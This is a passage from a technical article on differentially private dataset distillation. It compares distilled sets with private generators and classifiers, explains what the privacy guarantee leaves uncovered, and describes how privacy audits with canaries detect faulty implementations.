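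Larger networks improve accuracy with DP-SGD, but so far they have not done so with distilled sets. When Shi and colleagues trained different networks on their 500 distilled images at ε = 10, accuracy fell from 65.5% on the small network to 58.2% on ResNet-18 and 56.7% on the deeper DenseNet-121.

### Compared with a large synthetic dataset

A data holder who wants to share data can also train an image generator privately and release as many images as people need. *From Easy to Hard++* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces FETA-Pro, a method that does this without public data. It trains a small diffusion model first on noisy averages of the private images, then on simple images that reproduce noisy texture statistics, and finally on the private images themselves with DP-SGD. Classifiers trained on 60,000 of its images reached 37.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 and 47.0% at ε = 10.

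*DP-SAPF* (2026) starts from Stable Diffusion instead. It uses one noisy average gradient to find which parts of the model respond most to the records, and adapts only those parts with DP-SGD. Choosing them uses 0.17% of the privacy budget at ε = 10. Classifiers trained on images from an earlier method, which adapts more of the model, reached only 13.3% accuracy, probably because noise overwhelmed the weaker signals. Classifiers trained on DP-SAPF's images reached 73.1% at ε = 1 and 74.6% at ε = 10.

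The table compares the three kinds of release on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1. The classifiers differ between rows, and the two generator papers use a slightly stricter δ of about $2 \times 10^{-6}$.

| What the data holder releases | Public data | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 500 distilled images, NDPDC (2024) | None | 42.3% |
| 500 distilled images, Dosser with reuse only (2025) | None | 51.0% |
| 500 distilled images, Dosser (2025) | Stable Diffusion | 52.3% |
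| 500 distilled images, DP-GENG (2025) | Pre-trained generator | 55.9% |
| 60,000 generated images, FETA-Pro (2026) | None | 37.9% |
| Images from adapted Stable Diffusion (2026) | Stable Diffusion | 73.1% |
| Classifier, DP-SGD from scratch (2022) | None | 56.4% |
| Classifier, DP-SGD after random patterns (2023) | No real images | 72.3% |
| Classifier, DP-SGD after ImageNet (2026) | ImageNet | 94.7% |

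Without public data, 500 distilled images trained a better classifier than 60,000 generated ones. Distillation needs only the features that separate the classes, whereas a generator has to learn what whole images look like, and the noise at ε = 1 leaves too little information for that.

With a good public generator, the order reverses. *DP-SAPF* reports that PE alone, using Stable Diffusion, reached 67.5% accuracy at ε = 1. DP-GENG produces 50,000 PE images as its first step, so a data holder could release those too with no additional privacy loss. They might well train a better classifier than the 500 distilled images DP-GENG makes with them. PE scored no higher at ε = 10 than at ε = 1, which suggests that most of its accuracy comes from the public generator rather than the private records.

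Private synthetic data can also take the form of embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a pre-trained network represents images. In *Private Training & Data Generation by Clustering Embeddings* (2025), a small network trained on private synthetic embeddings set a new best result for private training on CIFAR-10, ahead of methods that train directly with DP-SGD.

### When a private distilled set is worth having

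The strongest reason to release a private distilled dataset is that recipients can train any number of networks on it without adding to ε. By contrast, each network trained directly on the records with DP-SGD uses more of the privacy budget. A data holder who wanted 20 such classifiers under a total ε of 1 could train each with an ε of only about 0.2.

A single private classifier can sometimes do the same job. Recipients can use it to label public images and then train their own networks on those labels, with no further privacy loss. This works only if they have suitable public images, which they would for frogs and trucks but might not for a rare type of scan.

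Distilled sets are smaller than generated ones but no safer to reuse, because the same rule protects both. Uncompressed, 500 CIFAR-10 images take up 1.5 megabytes, while 60,000 take up 184 megabytes. A recipient who trains hundreds of networks would also save a great deal of time, since each pass through the distilled set covers 1/120 as many images.

If storage is the only concern, the data holder could release the generator itself. FETA-Pro's diffusion model has 3.8 million weights, which take up about 15 megabytes, and recipients can make their own images with it.

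The recipients get the savings, but the data holder still has to make the distilled set. Training FETA-Pro on CIFAR-10 took Gong and colleagues 20.7 hours on a server with four graphics processors. DP-GENG needs a generator, 20 feature extractors and a teacher before distillation can begin, so the data holder still does the work of making a large synthetic dataset. Dosser avoids that work when it runs without auxiliary images.

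Privacy also lowers accuracy more when classes are small. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10, so the noise hides more of each class's signal. With 50 distilled images per class at ε = 1, DP-GENG reached 25.9% accuracy and NDPDC 11.5%, while distribution matching without privacy reached 43.6%. DP-GENG trailed the non-private method by about 18 points, compared with seven on CIFAR-10.

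Public data may also help less with medical records than with photographs of everyday objects. Mokhtari and colleagues tested private classifiers on chest X-rays. At ε = 1, a network pretrained on ImageNet reached an AUC of 0.785, while a simpler network trained without public data reached 0.782. ImageNet helped more on photographs of the retina, raising the AUC from 0.637 to 0.693. Without privacy, the ImageNet network scored 0.876 on the X-rays and 0.836 on the retinal photographs.

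The same difficulty affects generators. On retinal scans with four possible diagnoses, classifiers trained on images from adapted Stable Diffusion were right 44.6% of the time at ε = 1, compared with 27.1% for those trained on images from PE and 25% for guessing. Zheng and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both warn that their methods, Dosser and DP-GENG, may perform worse when no suitable generator exists. Neither group tested medical images, so the methods' accuracy on a hospital's scans is unknown.

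## What the guarantee does not cover, and how it is checked

The ε and δ of a private distilled set limit one record's effect on the process that the proof describes. Even if both numbers are correct, a person may have many records in the dataset, and the data holder may have used data or done training runs that the proof leaves out. The code may also differ from the proof.

### One photograph or one person

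The values of ε reported for private distillation protect a single record. To find the protection for someone with several photographs, remove the photographs one at a time and apply the definition at each step. For two photographs, with $D''$ as the dataset without either,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D') \in E] + \delta \le e^{2\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D'') \in E] + (1 + e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta.$$

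Under group privacy, the guarantee for $k$ photographs replaces ε with $k\varepsilon$ and δ with $\delta\,(e^{k\varepsilon} - 1)/(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)$. The table starts from ε = 1 and δ = $10^{-5}$ for one photograph. The last two columns apply to a single noisy average, where $k$ similar photographs can move the result $k$ times as far as one can.

| Photographs of one person | ε | δ | Highest advantage | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR |
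|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.00001 | 11% | 0.24% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.00004 | 21% | 0.53% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.0009 | 50% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.13 | 82% | 34% |
| 50 | 50 | above 1 | 100% | 100% |

With 50 photographs, the guarantee excludes nothing.

Zheng and Li reported an ε of 0.71 for CelebA faces distilled with NDPDC. By the central-limit approximation, this limits an attacker's advantage in detecting one photograph to about 8%. But CelebA contains about 20 photographs of each celebrity, and the limit for detecting 20 photographs of the same person is about 95%.

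A data holder can protect whole people by first averaging each person's features into a single record. This needs many people per class. The private face datasets that Chen, Zhu and colleagues used contain 150 people with 50 photographs each, and each person is a separate class. At ε = 1, the noise that hides one photograph in a class of 50 is more than three times as long as the class average. Hiding the person takes 50 times as much noise, which would leave nothing to learn from.

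Chen, Zhu and colleagues therefore measured how easily an attacker could link distilled faces to real people. The attacker compared each distilled face with photographs of all 150 people. For faces distilled with SRe2L, which generates images from a network trained on the private faces, the attacker picked the right person 29% of the time on a dataset with large age differences and 94% to 97% of the time on three others. Their method applies a secret rotation to the list of numbers that represents each face, then distils from the rotated versions. Attacks on these distilled faces succeeded 0.70% of the time on average, compared with 0.67% for guessing.

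That result has no ε and covers only the attacks tested. The rotation preserves the angles between people's representations, so an attacker with photographs of many of the 150 people could try to match the whole pattern of angles at once.

### Public data that may not be separate

Zheng and colleagues' method, Dosser, uses images from Stable Diffusion without counting them towards ε. They argue that LAION-5B, the web collection on which Stable Diffusion trained, contains no information related to CIFAR-10. They report no check of this, and it is hard to be sure because LAION-5B holds billions of web images and CIFAR-10's photographs also came from the web.

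Overlap between the private data and the generator's training data does little harm when the images show frogs, but it can expose information about people. Suppose a retail chain distils its camera recordings using a generator trained on web images, including one customer's holiday photographs. Differential privacy compares the results with and without that customer's recording in the chain's dataset. The generator learned from the holiday photographs in both cases, so ε doesn't limit what it reveals about the customer's face.

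The risk depends on how the method uses the generator. Dosser uses the generated images only to choose 500 directions in which to measure features, so it is unlikely to copy anyone's face. DP-GENG starts the distilled images from generated ones, and DP-SAPF releases the generator's images themselves.

*DPImageBench* (2025), a benchmark of private image generators, assumes that datasets are either sensitive or public, and that public ones raise no privacy concerns. Data holders can partly test this assumption. Chen, Zhu and colleagues compared their private identities with the public face collection they used for pre-training, and screened for similarity to reduce the overlap. If data holders cannot make such a check, they can train the generator privately within the same privacy budget, with some loss of accuracy.

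### Tuning on the private records

Researchers usually train or distil several times with different learning rates, clipping norms and numbers of steps, then keep the best result. Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, showed that the chosen settings can themselves reveal private records. They trained a simple classifier on 40 points and tuned how heavily training penalised errors. After they added eight outliers to one class, a different penalty worked best. Anyone who learned the chosen penalty could infer whether the outliers were in the data, even if the final training run was private.

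If every trial run is private, the leak is limited, but it can still be large. Suppose one run gives a bad score 20% of the time when a certain record is present and 50% of the time when it is absent, which is consistent with an ε of 0.92. The data holder makes ten runs and publishes the best. If the best score is bad, all ten runs were bad. The chance of that is about one in ten million with the record and one in a thousand without it, a ratio of about 9,500. The ε for the whole search is then ten times that of one run.

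Papernot and Steinke propose drawing the number of runs at random and keeping it secret, so a bad best score may only mean that there were few runs. With their recommended distribution and an average of ten runs, the chances in this example become 6% and 18%, a ratio of about 3. They prove that when δ = 0, the whole search has at most twice the ε of a single run, whatever the average number of runs.

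Koskela and Kulkarni (2023), in *Practical Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Subsampling*, found that existing private tuning methods considerably increase the privacy parameter ε and require a full training run for each trial. They tune on a random subset of the private data and extrapolate the best settings to the full dataset.

Papers on private distillation often omit the privacy loss from tuning. For handwritten digits and FashionMNIST, Zheng and colleagues used validation accuracy to choose how to divide the privacy budget between the generator and distillation, and they report results for five splits. Each run had a total ε of 1, and they report the same ε for the published result. If the validation images were private, simple composition gives a total ε of 5 for the five runs. A data holder could avoid some of this leakage by evaluating the runs on synthetic images,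 an option that *DPImageBench* also tests.

### Shuffled batches

DP-SGD's accounting assumes independent random sampling, but most programs shuffle the records once per pass and cut them into equal batches, because this is faster and suits the hardware. Abadi and colleagues mentioned the mismatch in their 2016 paper and made the assumption to simplify the analysis.

In *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) measured the difference for one pass through the data in 10,000 batches, with δ = $10^{-6}$.

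| Noise multiplier | ε with independent sampling | ε with shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 1.96 | above 10.99 |
| 1.3 | below 0.031 | above 0.26 |

At the lower noise level, shuffling gives hardly more protection than fixed batches whose contents everyone knows, for which ε is 10.997. Because the batches are all the same size, the batch that contains the record in question must contain one fewer of the others. If all the other records push the sum in the same direction, the attacker can tell from the sums which batch contains the record, and the benefit of random sampling is lost.

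*Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) found substantial gaps over many passes as well, and developed a way to sample independently at scale. The practice has persisted, though, and *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) still analyses shuffling as the method that practical programs use. The NDPDC and Dosser papers specify independent sampling, so their accounting is sound on this point if their code samples independently too.

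### Facts about everyone

Suppose a hospital privately distils 5,000 patient records, and the distilled set shows that smokers develop a certain lung disease more often. An insurer then raises all smokers' premiums. A smoker pays more whether or not their record was among the 5,000, so the increase does not violate differential privacy.

The guarantee can't hide such facts without making the distilled set useless. In the earlier example of a class of 5,000 records, the noise at ε = 1 barely changed the published average. The guarantee doesn't hide a data holder's own secrets either, such as how much a shop's customers spend on average. To hide that average, a retail chain has to treat each shop as one record and add correspondingly more noise, or leave the information out.

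### Turning an attack into a lower limit

A proof gives an upper limit on ε, and an audit gives a lower one. If the lower limit from the audit exceeds the ε in the proof, either the proof or the code is wrong. The standard audit has five steps:

1. Choose a dataset and a canary, such as a mislabelled image.
2. Run the private process many times with the canary and many times without it.
3. On a separate set of runs, pick the score threshold above which to guess that the canary was present.
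4. Count the correct and false alarms. Compute a confidence interval for each rate, then take the lowest plausible TPR and the highest plausible FPR.
5. Put these into the inequalities for membership inference, solved for ε:

$$\varepsilon \ge \max\Big\{\ln\frac{\text{TPR} - \delta}{\text{FPR}},\ \ln\frac{1 - \text{FPR} - \delta}{1 - \text{TPR}}\Big\}.$$

Without the confidence intervals, the result is only an "empirical epsilon" like that of Dong and colleagues. An attack with one correct alarm and no false ones would then appear to prove that ε is infinite.

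The same problem affects newer measures for face images. *Picture the Epsilon* (2026) compares four ways of turning the similarity between faces into a number like ε. It tests them on artificial processes with 400 identities, where the true ε is known. One measure was usually far too low but sometimes too high when the true ε was small, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on ε.

### A faulty implementation

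In 2022, Stevens and colleagues published a training method called backpropagation clipping, along with its code. It classified 98.9% of handwritten digits correctly at a stated ε of 0.21, about 30 times smaller than in the best earlier result. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) audited the code with a canary, a digit that had a wrong label and a small checkerboard in one corner.

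They trained 100,000 networks without the canary and 100,000 with it. The attack raised 174 false alarms and 4,922 correct ones. At ε = 0.21, the definition allows only about 215 correct alarms for that many false ones. With extremely cautious confidence intervals, the FPR was below 0.274% and the TPR above 4.491%, so

$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{0.04491 - 0.00001}{0.00274} \approx 2.79.$$

The cause was a wrong sensitivity value. The program averaged the loss over a batch of 4,096 records, which divided each record's signal by 4,096 before clipping. It then divided the sensitivity by 4,096 as well, so the noise was 4,096 times too small. Stevens and colleagues acknowledged the error and began increasing the noise, which substantially reduced accuracy.

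Tramèr and colleagues estimate that training 1,000 networks, which takes about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to refute the claim. An audit's lower bound can also be far below the true ε. With so little noise, the formal guarantee is close to worthless, but this attack proved only that ε was above 2.79.

Audits have also confirmed the problem with shuffling. In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on FashionMNIST at a stated ε of 1. Their audit gave a lower limit on the true ε of 3.46 with batches of 100 and 0.96 with batches of 1,000. Only the first result contradicts the stated value. They often found violations only with small batches and strong attackers, but differential privacy has to hold in those cases too.

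*A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* cites an audit of six popular private generators that found mistakes such as metadata copied directly from the original records.

### Audits from a single run

Hundreds or thousands of runs are out of the question for a large network or a slow distillation. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, plant many canaries at once and toss a coin to decide whether to include each one. After a single run, the auditor guesses which canaries the run used and may skip the uncertain ones. If the process has an ε guarantee with δ = 0, each guess is right with a probability of at most

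$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1},$$

which is 73% at ε = 1. Steinke and colleagues prove that the number of correct guesses can't systematically exceed what independent guesses with that probability would give. For 800 correct guesses out of 1,000, their simplest formula shows with 95% confidence that ε is at least 1.16. For 80 out of 100, it gives only 0.74.

The number of guesses also limits what an audit can detect. Even 100 correct guesses out of 100 prove only that ε is at least about 3.5. On CIFAR-10, Steinke and colleagues audited a network whose ε had a proven upper limit of 4. Their auditor could see the weights throughout training and obtained a lower limit of 1.8. The canaries reduced accuracy by less than five points.

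Auditors who see only the final model get much looser limits. *UniAud* (2025) warns that such audits may understate the real risk, and that one-run methods lose power as the number of canaries grows. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) treats each coin toss as a message sent through a noisy channel to work out when a single run can give a good audit.

Other researchers have tried to get more evidence from each run. In *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025), one variant has the auditor sort the canaries into groups, use one from each group in training, and then guess which one it was. Guessing correctly among many candidates is stronger evidence than correctly guessing whether a single canary was used. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) designs canaries that are easy to detect but interfere little with one another. *Let's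 Ask Gauss* (2026) proposes another improvement to one-run audits, and *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) tries to avoid the extra run.

### Has anyone audited private distillation?

No outside audit of PSG, DP-KIP, NDPDC, Dosser or DP-GENG appears to have been published. Carlini, Feldman and Nasr tested distribution matching without noise, and Zhao and Zhang excluded synthetic data made with differential privacy. Shi and colleagues attacked their own method, DP-GENG, but averaged the results over ordinary images. *DPImageBench* calls for audits of private image generation in general.

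Related work shows that such audits are feasible. *What do you want from theory alone?* (2024) audits implementations of PrivBayes and MST, two private generators of tabular data. *Phantoms and Disclosures* (2026) directly audits the synthetic data released from a single run, whatever method produced it.

An audit of NDPDC could prepare 1,000 unusual images, called canaries, add each to the training data on a coin toss, and run the distillation once. The auditor would then score each canary by how strongly the noisy feature sums for its class align with its own features, and use the scores to guess which canaries were included. If the stated ε is 1, about 770 correct guesses out of 1,000 would refute the claim with 95% confidence, ignoring δ. Guessing would be harder for someone who had only the finished images. The same test on DP-GENG could show whether its code contains the inverted noise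 formula.

Such an audit would still miss some errors. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) points out that tests based only on inputs and outputs work poorly on long chains of different components, and DP-GENG is such a chain. The paper proposes a tool that developers can use while writing a program to check its internal behavior as well as its inputs and outputs.

### What to publish with a private distilled set

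*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, advises data holders to understand every component of their generator and to track where the synthetic data goes afterwards. For a distilled set, the accompanying documentation should state:

- ε and δ, whether neighbouring datasets differ by adding or by replacing a record, and whether a record is a photograph or a person. If it is a photograph, it should also give the largest number that any one person has.
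- Everything that used the private records, including starting images, soft labels, class sizes, generators, teachers and tuning runs, and which of these ε covers.
- Any public data or pre-trained models, and what the data holder did to check for overlap with the private records.
- The clipping norm, noise multiplier, sampling rate, number of steps and privacy accountant, and how the code actually forms its batches.
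- Earlier releases from the same records, with the total ε for all of them.
- The code, and the result of any audit, with its confidence level and what the auditor could see.
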